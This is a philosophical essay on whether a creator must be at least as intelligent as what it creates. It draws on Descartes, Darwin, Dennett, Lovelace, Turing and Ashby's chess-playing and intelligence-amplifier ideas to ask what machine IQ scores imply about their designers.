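# Whether a creator must be at least as intelligent as what it creates, and what this means for the IQ scores of machines

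## What does the claim say, and what would follow from it?

The creator principle is the claim that a creator is always at least as intelligent as anything it creates. People have applied it to God and the world, to parents and children, and, since the first electronic computers, to engineers and their machines. Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* opens with a similar slogan, "You cannot make a machine to think for you". Turing called it a commonplace that people usually accept without question, and set out to question it. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) had an imaginary critic argue that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. Ashby disagreed but found the argument plausible enough to deserve a careful answer.

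If the principle is true, no machine that people build can be more intelligent than people. A less familiar consequence is that if a machine scored 150 on an IQ test, we could conclude that its designers have an IQ of at least 150.

### Intelligence, IQ and language models

Intelligence here means the ability to do well across many different mental tasks, such as remembering, reasoning, calculating and using words. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) similarly defines a system as generally intelligent to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals under many different conditions.

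An IQ, or intelligence quotient, is a test score that places a person relative to other people. The most common test is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Its third edition has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests, according to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, and the examiner combines the results into one score. Before publishing the test, its makers give it to a norm sample, a large group chosen to represent the population. They then set the scale so that this group's average is 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 115 outscores about 84 percent of people, a person with 130 about 98 percent, and a person with 147 all but about one in 1,150.

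An IQ is therefore a kind of rank, not an amount like weight, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70. The ranks also have a practical upper limit. Ashby, using the psychologist David Wechsler's figures and similar results, noted that few people score above 150 and nobody scores above 200. On the bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher.

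A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on such models. During training, a program automatically compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts a vast number of internal settings to make the next predictions slightly better. The developers choose the text, the arrangement of the settings and the rule for adjusting them, but they do not write the model's answers or fix the settings by hand.

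### From the principle to a ceiling on machines

I(x) stands for the intelligence of x, and we assume for now that one scale can measure both people and machines. The argument for a ceiling is as follows.

1. If C creates A, then I(C) ≥ I(A). (This is the creator principle.)
2. Every human artefact has a human creator, who may be one person or a group.
3. So no human artefact is more intelligent than the person or group that created it.
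4. No person or group is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being.
5. So no human artefact is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being.

The steps are valid, but step 4, though trivially true for a single person, is doubtful for a group, since a firm can design an airliner that none of its employees could design alone. Someone who drops step 4 for groups can still conclude that no artefact is more intelligent than humanity working together. This conclusion is much weaker, because it allows for a machine that is more intelligent than every individual human.

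The principle also applies to machines that build machines. If people build M₁, M₁ builds M₂ and M₂ builds M₃, then I(people) ≥ I(M₁) ≥ I(M₂) ≥ I(M₃), so intelligence can only stay level or fall along the chain. The statistician I. J. Good argued the opposite in 1965, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If the creator principle is true, people could never build Good's first machine, and even if it existed, it could not design a machine more intelligent than itself. The engineer Robert J. Marks sides with the principle in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* (2018). He quotes the software developer François Chollet's statement that a single human brain, on its own, cannot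 design a greater intelligence than itself, and adds that a computer cannot do so either.

### From a machine's score back to its makers

If C has at least as much intelligence as A, as step 1 says, then a measurement of A also sets a minimum for C. Religious writers reason in this direction when they argue from the human mind to a greater mind behind it. A popular example on Cybersalt, a small Christian website, is that nothing can be greater than its cause, so people can never make a robot more complex than themselves, and something very intelligent must have produced the lesser intelligence of people. The editor who introduced a reprint of Ashby's paper remarked that the Argument from Design for God's existence rests on the allegedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put in. The inference about IQ has the same form, with a software company in place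 of God and a machine's test score in place of the human mind.

Suppose, then, that a language model scores 147. The figure is realistic: Aigazine reported it for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on an online test from Mensa Norway. Suppose also that every designer of the model takes a proper IQ test and that none of them scores above 135. (This second figure is an invention for the example.) Now consider four statements:

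1. A creator is at least as intelligent as anything it creates.
2. These designers are the model's creator.
3. The score of 147 measures the model's intelligence on the same scale as people's.
4. No designer has an IQ above 135.

These claims cannot all be true, and rejecting any of them has a drawback. If the principle holds and the designers are the creator, then the designers are at least as intelligent as the model. If the model's 147 means what a person's 147 means, then at least one designer should score 147 or higher, assuming again that a group is no more intelligent than its most intelligent member. The highest score among the designers was twelve points lower.

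A defender of the principle can reject the designers' scores. Tests do err, and a single underrated designer would be enough to restore consistency, so this is easy to accept in one isolated case. It becomes harder to accept each time it is repeated. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the same test and that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 the following year. By this reasoning, the minimum IQ of OpenAI's best designer rose by fourteen points in about a year, though nobody had tested a designer. If a machine ever scored higher than any person can, the defender could no longer explain the result by saying that a designer had been underrated. Correcting the human scores whenever they conflict with the principle also makes the principle impossible to test.

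One can deny that the score measures the model's intelligence on the human scale. RIOT IQ (2025), which sells IQ tests, does so without qualification, arguing that giving ChatGPT an IQ misunderstands what both IQ and intelligence mean. The principle could then still be true, but a score of 147 would no longer imply that the designers' intelligence is at least 147. A sceptic about machines who takes this view also cannot consistently cite a low score as proof that machines fall short of people.

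Perhaps the designers are not the creator, or are only a small part of it. Chollet holds something like this. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies advanced AI, quotes him as writing that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, will create superhuman AI. He counts books, computers, mathematics and the internet as part of the process. The idea is appealing for a language model, since millions of people wrote the training text. But if civilisation is the creator, the ceiling rises to the level of civilisation, and Chollet accepts that civilisation may produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human. Civilisation also has no IQ, because there is no norm sample of civilisations to rank it against. Chollet still keeps a ceiling for the next generation. He says those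 AIs could no more develop an AI greater than themselves than any of us can. MIRI objects that this needs a further reason, since an AI might be faster than people and better suited to programming, and the amount of work that people needed for a task does not determine how much an AI would need.

The remaining choice is to give up the principle. Anyone who does so has to explain where the extra intelligence comes from if the maker did not have it, which is not trivial. Giving up the principle also doesn't prove that any actual machine is more intelligent than its makers. People would have to settle that by observation.

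Anyone who says that a machine's IQ score of 150 proves that a designer would also score 150 must rely on all of the first three statements. They can respond to the designers' lower scores only by disputing those scores.

### Four versions of the principle

People who assert the principle do not all mean the same thing by it, and the versions stand or fall on different grounds.

Taken as a definition, the principle means that whatever an artefact achieves is credited to its maker. This seems right for some machines. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, and a machine that looks up its replies in the list. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and Block concluded that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. But he explicitly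 refused to extend this to every machine. He wrote that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is the child's however much the parents did to produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, dismisses the definitional version with a quip about Einstein's mother. The definition also doesn't help with the worked example, because even if the designers are credited with the model's 147, they will still score 135 when they take the test themselves.

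The metaphysical version derives the principle from a general law that an effect cannot exceed its cause. Cybersalt's argument is of this kind and has a typical weakness. It moves from "greater" in the law to "more complex" in the step about robots, and then to intelligence in the conclusion, and each of these changes needs a defence.

A mathematical version of the claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A closed system, which takes in neither data nor true randomness, cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity. Some critics of self-improving AI infer that a mind without outside input cannot make itself more intelligent, and similar reasoning would imply a limit on what any maker can make. The theorem is sound, but the inference also assumes that more intelligence requires more complexity. Yudkowsky, who sets out the argument to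 reject it, denies that premise.

The last of the four is an empirical generalisation. Mind Matters (2018), the online magazine that also published Marks's piece, quotes Chollet's argument that out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so a single human over a single lifetime cannot. Chollet calls this "a purely empirical statement". It is the most open to evidence of the four, since one clear success would refute it. But the figure of billions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because nearly all of those people lived before there were computers and hardly any of them tried.

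### What counts as creating, and as being more intelligent

The word "create" covers several relations, and the principle is much more believable for some than for others. A watchmaker designs a watch and chooses every part. Parents have a child without choosing how its brain works, and many children are more intelligent than both parents. Natural selection produced the human mind but has no intelligence to compare with it. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly discusses all of these in a few paragraphs, from fathers with greater sons to the descent of armadillos from single cells, and treats them as one puzzle about how the lesser produces the greater.

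A defender can reply that the principle only concerns deliberate design, so the children and the armadillos are not counterexamples. But this narrower principle may not apply to language models. Their developers design the training procedure, which then produces the abilities, so their role is somewhere between a watchmaker's and a parent's. A defender who counts training as creating has to explain why it is more like making a watch than raising a child. If training doesn't count, the principle gives no grounds for inferring anything about the developers from a model's score.

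"At least as intelligent" is no clearer. If it means at least as good at each task, the principle is false. Kelly estimates that the calculators schoolchildren use are thousands of times better at arithmetic than the children will ever be, and the engineers who made the calculators can't match them either. The natural reply is that arithmetic is only one of the many skills that make up intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of a program that can be a chess champion but lack the general intelligence even to play checkers. A defender might instead say that a machine surpasses its maker only if it does better at every task. This would make the principle very hard to refute but nearly worthless, since a machine that outdid everyone at mathematics, law and medicine would still not count as more intelligent if it were worse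 than its maker at counting the letters in a word.

Disagreements about actual programs often result from this choice. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote in 2005 that a creator need not always be as smart as his creatures, referring to programs that found solutions their programmers had not thought of. Patheos' *Quote of the Day (N. Katherine Hayles)* quotes her remark approvingly and says the programs were certainly faster than their programmers, but leaves open whether they were smarter. The blogger and Hayles could agree on everything the programs did and still disagree about whether that made them smarter.

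Most people want an overall comparison, in which strengths make up for weaknesses, so someone must decide how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can do so without being arbitrary. They write that one set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different number. If they are right, then for a machine that is far better than its designers at some tasks and far worse at others, the principle is neither true nor false until somebody chooses the weights. An IQ test comes with weights, but its makers chose them and the tasks with people in mind.

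## Why has it seemed that a lesser thing cannot make a greater one?

Everyday examples seem to confirm the creator principle. Potters can do more than pots, and Kevin Kelly remarks on The Technium that puppets cannot breathe, statues cannot reproduce and paintings cannot grow. Such cases suggest to people that something is always lost between the maker and the thing made. But they show only what has usually happened. We need an argument to conclude that a lesser thing *cannot* make a greater one, and the most famous one is nearly four hundred years old.

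### Descartes's rule about causes

In *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes tried to prove that God exists, starting only from his own mind. In the third meditation he states a rule he considers obvious to anyone who thinks clearly, that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He asks where the effect could get its reality if not from the cause, and how the cause could give it that reality without having it. He infers that nothing comes from nothing, and that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect.

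Descartes treats reality as a matter of degree, which is odd to a modern reader, for whom a thing either exists or doesn't. He means that the more a thing can exist on its own, the more reality it has. A stone is a substance, something that can exist by itself, so it has more reality than its shape, which exists only as the shape of something. God, as an infinite substance, has more reality than any finite one.

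Descartes doesn't require a cause to resemble its effect, but it must contain what it produces either "formally" or "eminently". A cause contains a property formally if it has that property itself, as a fire that heats a room is hot. It contains the property eminently if it has something of a higher kind that can produce it. Jonathan Bennett, editor of *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (2017), explains this with triangles. If God causes someone's idea of a triangle, nobody wants to conclude that God is triangular, so Descartes would say that God has triangularity in a higher form.

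In one of these replies, Descartes applies the rule to a person who has the idea of a very intricate machine. The person may have seen such a machine, may know a great deal of mechanics, or may be clever enough to invent it without previous knowledge. In each case, he argues, all the intricacy in the idea must already exist in its cause, in the same form or a higher one. This comes close to the claim that engineers cannot put more into a machine than they have in themselves. But someone who has only seen the machine doesn't need to be clever. The rule sets a minimum only for the total cause, which includes the machine the person saw and whoever built it, not for the person who draws the plans. The total cause of a language model includes the millions of people who wrote its training text, so even if Descartes is right, we can't infer anything about a designer's IQ from his rule.

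### Is intelligence something a cause must have in order to give?

Descartes applied his rule to minds. He argues that since he is a thinking thing with an idea of God, whatever caused him must also be a thinking thing with that idea. In the Second Replies he says that God has knowledge and power formally, but has length and number only eminently. On his view, therefore, a body cannot be the source of a mind, although a mind can be the source of bodily properties without being a body.

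This implies that a thinker must come from a thinker. But the scale of reality doesn't obviously imply that a thinker with an IQ of 150 must come from one with an IQ of at least 150, because a dull person and a brilliant person are both finite substances and so have the same degree of reality. To derive the creator principle, we would have to treat every additional bit of intelligence as a further perfection that needs its own source. Descartes gives this some support when he writes that the power of thinking can exist in another being to a greater degree than in us. The argument then depends on whether a cause must have whatever it gives.

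Some things do work like this. A person who gives away ten coins must have had ten coins, and physicists have found that energy, too, is never created from nothing. Most properties are different. Two cold sticks become hot when someone rubs them together. The energy comes from the person's arms, but the high temperature is new. Someone who folds a flat sheet of paper into a plane gives it the ability to glide, although neither the person nor the flat sheet could glide. So the answer to Descartes's second question is that a cause can give a property it lacks by rearranging things that have other properties.

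Intelligence seems to depend on arrangement in the same way, since the atoms of a brain are no cleverer than other atoms. Descartes would have denied this, because he thought that no body can think. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to treat intelligence differently from gliding, but the reason is his theory of the mind and no longer the general rule about causes. (Some critics of evolution claim that information obeys a conservation law like that of energy, but this is a mathematical claim and needs a mathematical answer.)

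### Flies from sun and rain

The Second Objections, written chiefly by the French priest and mathematician Marin Mersenne, argue that an effect can have something its cause lacks. Their example is that flies, other animals and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life, although life is nobler than anything merely bodily. The example relies on the belief, common at the time, that small animals arise directly from warm mud.

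Descartes did not dispute the biology, but replied that animals have no reason, so they have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. If they did have one, it must have come from somewhere else, and sun, rain and earth would not be their complete cause. He added that it would be irrational to doubt such an evident rule just because we haven't found all the causes of a fly.

Descartes adds unknown causes whenever the known ones fall short, so no observation could count against his rule. A defender of the creator principle might similarly raise the designers' IQ scores whenever a machine beats them. His remark about reason is more informative, because we can infer from it what would have troubled him. People reason and flies don't, so he could not have dismissed a case of reason arising from things without reason as he dismissed the flies, but nobody could show him such a case in 1641.

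### The trickle-down theory of creation

The argument that intricate things must have an intelligent maker is now best known from the English clergyman William Paley. According to *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, Paley held that anything as intricate as a watch needs a maker, and that living beings, which are also intricate, must have had one too. The paper also reports a reply by the science journalist George Johnson, who suggested that Paley may have had things backwards and that a God who builds machines is a reflection of ourselves. Johnson's suggestion might explain the argument's appeal, but it doesn't explain where the intricacy of living things came from.

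Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explains how a process without intelligence can produce intelligent beings. Organisms differ from one another, and their offspring inherit many of the differences. Differences that help an organism leave more offspring become more common, and later differences build on them. This process doesn't require anyone to know what an eye or a brain is for, yet over about four billion years on Earth it has produced both, including brains that can do philosophy.

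In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), which he published anonymously, the early critic Beverley protested that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of Absolute Wisdom. According to Darwin, he wrote in capitals, a perfect and beautiful machine can come about although "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The American philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes this passage (with the author's names in the wrong order) in *In Darwin’s Wake, Where Am I?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association for 2000–2001. Dennett accepts it as a fair description but thinks that Darwin was right.

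Dennett describes the older view as the belief that a maker must always be grander and cleverer than what it makes. Blacksmiths make horseshoes and potters make pots, never the other way round. He called this the "trickle-down theory of creation" in an interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel. *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, an article on the website of the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler, quotes the interview disapprovingly. In his address, Dennett also reproduces a creationist leaflet with questions about whether readers know of any building without a builder, any painting without a painter or any car without a maker, and space for details if they answer yes. The questions seem unanswerable because people make everything on the list, whereas a similar question about trees would have raised the very point in dispute.

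Many people suspect that a process without understanding could produce a brain only by impossible luck. Dennett cites the writer William Poundstone's figure for the chance that a monkey types *Hamlet* by accident, which is 1 in 50 multiplied by itself 150,000 times. Selection does far better because it keeps partial successes. If someone locks each correct character in place as soon as the monkey types it, the monkey needs an average of 50 attempts per character, or about 7.5 million keystrokes for the whole play. At five keystrokes a second, that takes less than three weeks. This comparison exaggerates evolution's efficiency, because whoever locks the characters must already know the play, while natural selection has no target and keeps whatever helps an organism reproduce at the time. But it does show how much keeping and copying lucky finds helps.

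This process does not get something from nothing either. Philosophy News quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines Darwin promising to produce design if he is given order and time. Order here means only the mindless regularity of physics. Dennett adds that some of the products speed up the later stages. He calls these "cranes", in contrast to "skyhooks", which would lift things by a miracle. A mind is one of these cranes, and its parts are cranes too.

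Natural selection cannot remember, reason or calculate, but it produced beings that can. Human intelligence is therefore a counterexample to the general rule that a cause must have whatever it gives, and one counterexample is enough to refute a rule that allows no exceptions. According to The New York Review of Books, Paley's conclusion that God designed living things might still be true, but Darwin showed that it was not scientifically inevitable, because order can in principle arise without a maker more complex than the things it makes.

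### Was evolution guided?

A believer can accept Darwin's biology and add that God guided the process. Kelly describes a range of such views, from Intelligent Design to the mystical belief that minds on Earth are local manifestations of an Over Mind. In all of these views, the lesser only seems to produce the greater, because something greater still is working through it.

No fossil could rule out a guide who acts only through mutations that look random. Someone who believes in such a guide for reasons independent of the creator principle can consistently deny that evolution is a counterexample to it. But if their only reason is that the principle requires a guide, they would be arguing in a circle by using the guide to defend the principle.

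This defence also applies to machines, because a supreme mind that can work through mutation and death to produce people can work through engineers to produce computers. Kelly notes that on these views any other created intelligence would presumably draw on the same great source as ours. The upper limit for a machine would then be God's intelligence rather than the engineers'. A person who believes that God guided evolution can keep the principle but can't use it to show that machines will never be more intelligent than people.

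A defender could instead call evolution itself intelligent. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* describes nature as a better engineer, chemist and information theorist than any human, although the simplest organisms don't know that there are laws of nature to exploit. It treats natural selection as a significant but insufficient part of the explanation. If intelligence just means producing excellent designs, evolution may have more of it than we do, and the principle survives. But evolution has none of the abilities that an IQ test measures. And under this broad definition, the automatic training of a language model could count as intelligent too. The principle would then require the training process, rather than the people who started it, to be at least as intelligent as the model.

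### Who made the maker?

If every intelligence must have a creator at least as intelligent as itself, then our maker must also have a maker, and so on without end. The creator principle alone doesn't lead to this endless chain, because it only concerns things that have a creator. The chain also requires the assumption that every intelligence has one.

Descartes discusses this regress in the Third Meditation, where he asks whether the cause of his mind exists through itself or through something else. If it exists through itself, he argues, it has the power to possess every perfection it can conceive of, so it is God. If it exists through something else, we ask the same question of that thing, and so on until we reach a final cause. He thinks the series cannot go on forever, especially because he is asking what keeps him in existence now, not only what produced him in the past.

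So the theist's answer is that one mind has no maker. This is consistent, and it is more than an arbitrary exception if God's nature includes existence, as Descartes also argued. But the Dutch theologian Caterus pointed out in the First Objections that existing "from itself" can mean that a thing gives itself existence, or only that nothing else does. The second meaning gives no reason to think the thing is unlimited. It didn't exist beforehand, so it could not have chosen its own perfections, and its limits might belong to its nature.

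Caterus was questioning a proof of God, but his point also applies to the creator principle. Theists and Darwinians both accept that some intelligence was not made by another intelligence. Theists believe this intelligence came first and was the greatest of all, while Darwinians believe it began very slight, in animals with simple nervous systems, and grew. The creator principle can't help us decide between these accounts, because neither includes an intelligent creator that made something more intelligent than itself.

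### Einstein's mother

Parents do seem able to have children more intelligent than themselves. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a builder is "by definition" as smart as what it builds, and compares it to arguing that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". He adds that even if a future ecology is in some sense implicit in one self-replicating molecule in a tidal pool, the ecology can do far more than the molecule.

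A simple model from genetics gives an idea of how often children surpass their parents. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences in a population that goes with inherited genetic differences whose effects add up. Suppose that it is 0.6 for IQ, that people choose partners without regard to IQ, and that both parents score 120. Then

- expected IQ of the child = 100 + h² × (parents' average − 100) = 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 112
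- standard deviation around that figure = 15 × √(1 − h⁴/2) = 15 × √0.82 ≈ 13.6.

If both parents have an IQ of 120, their child will probably score lower, because part of the parents' 20-point lead over the average came from luck or upbringing that they don't pass on. To exceed both parents, the child must score more than 8 points, or 0.59 standard deviations, above expectation. On a bell curve this happens about 28 percent of the time. If both parents score 140, the chance falls to about 12 percent, and it stays above zero however high the parents score.

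The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Changing it gives the following results for two parents at 120:

| Heritability | Expected IQ of child | Standard deviation | Children above both parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15.0 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 108 | 14.4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 112 | 13.6 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 116 | 12.4 | 37% |
| 1 | 120 | 10.6 | 50% |

The model leaves a lot out. People tend to choose partners who resemble them, siblings share a home, genes can interact, and a population's average can shift between generations. Each of these would change the percentages, but children would still vary, and some would surpass both parents. The extra points don't have to exist in either parent beforehand, because each parent passes on a random half of his or her genes, and a child can receive a better combination than either parent has. The child may also be luckier in other ways.

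Someone who treats the principle as a definition can still insist on crediting parents with everything their child achieves. In a thought experiment by Dennett, Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If the text was in the creature's memory from the start, Frankenstein is the author and the creature is just a fancy word processor. But if Frankenstein gave it only invented memories and a desire to write, and it tried out ideas, threw most of them away and improved the rest, then the creature did most of the work of finding the play. Frankenstein could claim that work as his own only if he had foreseen all of it in the finest detail, which Dennett remarks would also make him God. By this test, Einstein's mother can take credit for having him but not for relativity, since she didn't foresee in such detail how he would arrive at it.

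### Retreating to designers

The obvious reply is that parents don't design their children. Evolution doesn't design anything either, and perhaps it isn't even a creator, since creating seems to require an intention. Descartes went further, writing that his parents "only implanted certain dispositions in the matter" that his mind inhabits and did not produce him as a thinking thing. But engineers also only arrange matter. If we treat them as Descartes treated parents, any mind in a machine must come from somewhere else, and we can't infer anything about the engineers' intelligence from the machine's.

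A defender can avoid both counterexamples by limiting the principle to intelligent designers, but must then give up the general rule that an effect can never exceed its cause. Natural selection and parents are causes of human intelligence, whether or not we call them creators. If they can produce more intelligence than they have, the general rule is false, and the defender can't use it to argue about computers. The narrower claim, that an intelligent being cannot deliberately design something more intelligent than itself, may still be true, but it no longer has the support of the general rule that made it seem obvious.

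The narrower claim is also rather strange. If a process without any intelligence can produce a mind greater than itself, it is unclear why a process under intelligent direction could not. A designer could copy natural selection by writing a program that generates variants, tests them and keeps the best. If such a program produced a mind more intelligent than the programmer's, and the programmer counts as its designer, the narrower claim would be false. Otherwise the claim could still be true, but people could build machines more intelligent than themselves as long as they didn't design them in detail.

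People may still be unable to do this in practice. *Complexity and Intelligence* mentions an estimate that 10⁴⁴ organisms have lived on Earth, and nobody can run a test on that scale. Evolution shows that a mindless process can produce minds given enormous amounts of time and material, but not that people can do it with much less. Kelly points out that a frog will never invent a mind greater than its own, and he thinks we too may lack something the task requires. But we could only learn that by trying, and a limit on human abilities would give us no reason to think that creators in general have one.

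Defending a stronger claim requires a reason that applies to designers but not to evolution or parents. The reason usually given is the assumption behind Beverley's outrage, that a designer must know how to do something before making a machine that does it well.

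## Can a machine do better than its designer knows how to do?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished building. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that the public still believed much the same thing, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and he wanted people to give up this belief entirely.

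Turing had answered Lovelace in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to reply that the surprise was his own mental act and no credit to the machine. He thought people who believe machines can never surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If so, a person who had just learned the rules of chess would know the best move in every position.

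Whether Lovelace's phrase is true depends on what we are supposed to know. To order a machine to do something, a designer must know a procedure, but she doesn't have to know its result. Suppose she wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If someone suggests 83 and 97, she can check them with one multiplication. Otherwise, she can divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, until one divides it exactly. That takes 23 divisions, because the first to do so is 83, the 23rd prime. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still check suggested factors in an instant, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer reliably find them in a lifetime.

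The same procedure works for many other problems:

1. The designer states a criterion, such as "divides 8,051 exactly".
2. The machine generates a candidate.
3. The machine tests the candidate against the criterion.
4. The machine keeps the candidate if it passes, or if it is the best so far, and otherwise discards it and returns to step 2.

The designer understands every step and still learns the answer from the machine. But she does know how to factor 8,051, since she could do the 23 divisions herself, so in this example the machine only saves her time. The interesting question is whether a machine can also have better judgement than its designer, for instance about which side is winning a game.

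### Ashby's chess player

In March 1952, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He was speaking at one of the Macy conferences, where engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed control and communication in machines and living things. He wanted to know whether the machine could develop a better strategy than its designer was able to give it. He set aside machines that win by brute calculation, because nobody doubted that a machine could calculate faster than a person.

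Ashby compared the designer to a father who plays chess badly but wants his son to become champion. If the father tells the boy which moves to make, the boy will play no better than his father. The father would do better to let him play and learn from the results. Ashby proposed that a machine could make random changes to how it played, keeping those that won and discarding those that lost, so its designer would not need to know in advance which changes were good.

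Two engineers at the meeting, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do just as well. They had a point. A program that tried divisors of 8,051 at random would find 83 eventually, but it would waste time on repeats, and a random number generator contains no knowledge of chess. But their objection applies only to one way of generating candidates, and it doesn't rule out a machine that outplays its designer. The machine gets its information about chess by testing a variation and finding out who won, whether the variation came from a list or a coin toss.

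In the discussion, Ashby agreed to restate the question as whether the machine can gather statistics faster than its maker. Doing so could give the machine better judgement. Suppose that a change of style raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, and ignore draws. Over n games, luck alone typically shifts the share of wins by about 0.5/√n. The two-point improvement is twice this size after 2,500 games. A person who plays ten games a day needs 250 days to play that many, while a machine that plays one game a second needs 42 minutes. A one-point improvement takes 10,000 games, which is nearly three years for the person and less than three hours for the machine. The machine can therefore build a style out of many small improvements that its designer would not have detected.

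Ashby published a paper on the question in the same year, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (listed with the conference talk in Asaro 1999, *Bibliography*). According to the editor's introduction to the 1981 reprint, the paper concludes that a machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in. Its true Designer, on this account, is the explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information. For a chess machine, that environment consists of opponents, positions and results. As with Descartes's total cause, the engineers alone therefore need not be as capable as the machine.

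### A small choice that directs a large one

In 1956 Ashby turned the idea into a general plan for an "intelligence-amplifier". He compared the designer to a stoker, who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace. This takes two stages. The stoker spends a little energy lifting the coal, and the burning coal then releases much more, so the law of conservation of energy still holds. Medieval engineers, thinking of levers and pulleys, might have argued that no machine can amplify a man's power, because no machine worked by a man can put out more work than he puts in. Ashby thought a designer could, like the stoker, use a small amount of selection to start a process that does most of the selecting.

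He measured selection in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so picking one out of N takes log₂ N bits. In his example, a man who knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

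This example is weaker than Ashby suggests. The man has to tell the secretary the name, and the name alone picks out one entry in 50,000, so he has already supplied everything that the secretary needs. The designer of a search is in a different position. She supplies the condition "divides 8,051 exactly", which also picks out the answer, but she can't tell from the condition what the answer is. So the machine adds no information in the strict sense that Bigelow and Wiesner had in mind. It does the work of turning a description of the answer into the answer. (Whether the mathematics of information puts a ceiling on what such work can achieve is a separate question.)

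If a machine generates four candidates and keeps the best, it supplies 2 bits of selection. If it generates a billion, it supplies about 30. Bits measure how choosy the machine is, not how good the result is, which also depends on the candidates. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best candidate is typically this far above the average one:

| Candidates | Bits of selection | Best candidate, in standard deviations above average |
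|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 6.1 |

Each additional thousandfold increase in the number of candidates improves quality less than the one before. It usually works better to keep a good candidate and vary it, as in natural selection, because the new candidates then start from a higher average.

Ashby thought geniuses are remarkable for their ability to discard bad ideas, though we admire them for producing new ones. He wrote that new ideas are easy to produce, and that a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can supply any number of them. He calculated that if the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air were read as a code, they would spell out a particular 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may also write a true equation, but will write false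 ones just as readily.

Ashby's example was the homeostat, a machine made of four interacting boxes of components, each with a needle. The machine rests only when all four needles stay in their central positions. If a bystander changes the settings so that the needles drift, the machine tries new settings until the needles settle again. Ashby provided about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and did not work out which would succeed. He also proved that if a machine of this kind ever comes to rest, it does so in a state that meets the criterion. The proof is short because he specified that the machine keeps changing in every other state.

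Ashby concluded that such systems "are not bounded by the powers of their designers". The homeostat is weak evidence for this, since keeping four needles in the middle takes little intelligence. A workman with a thousand horsepower at his command has about 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby wrote that an intelligence-amplifier of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure doesn't support his conclusion either, because an IQ is only a rank among people and a score that high has no meaning.

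### What the search costs

Ashby's theorem guarantees a solution only if the process comes to rest, and he devoted the second half of his paper to how long that might take. If a problem has n parts and each part has k possible values, there are kⁿ combinations to test. His example was a chess position with ten white and ten black men, each of which can move to about six squares. He calculated that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both sides.

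This figure is far too high for real chess, because Ashby counted as if all ten men of one colour moved at every turn. A player moves only one man and therefore has about 10 × 6 = 60 choices, not 6¹⁰ (about 60 million). Two moves by each side give 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which the machine could test in 13 seconds. But four moves by each side would take the same machine more than five years, and six would take about 69 million years. Brute calculation was therefore less hopeless at chess than Ashby thought, but it still wasn't enough on its own.

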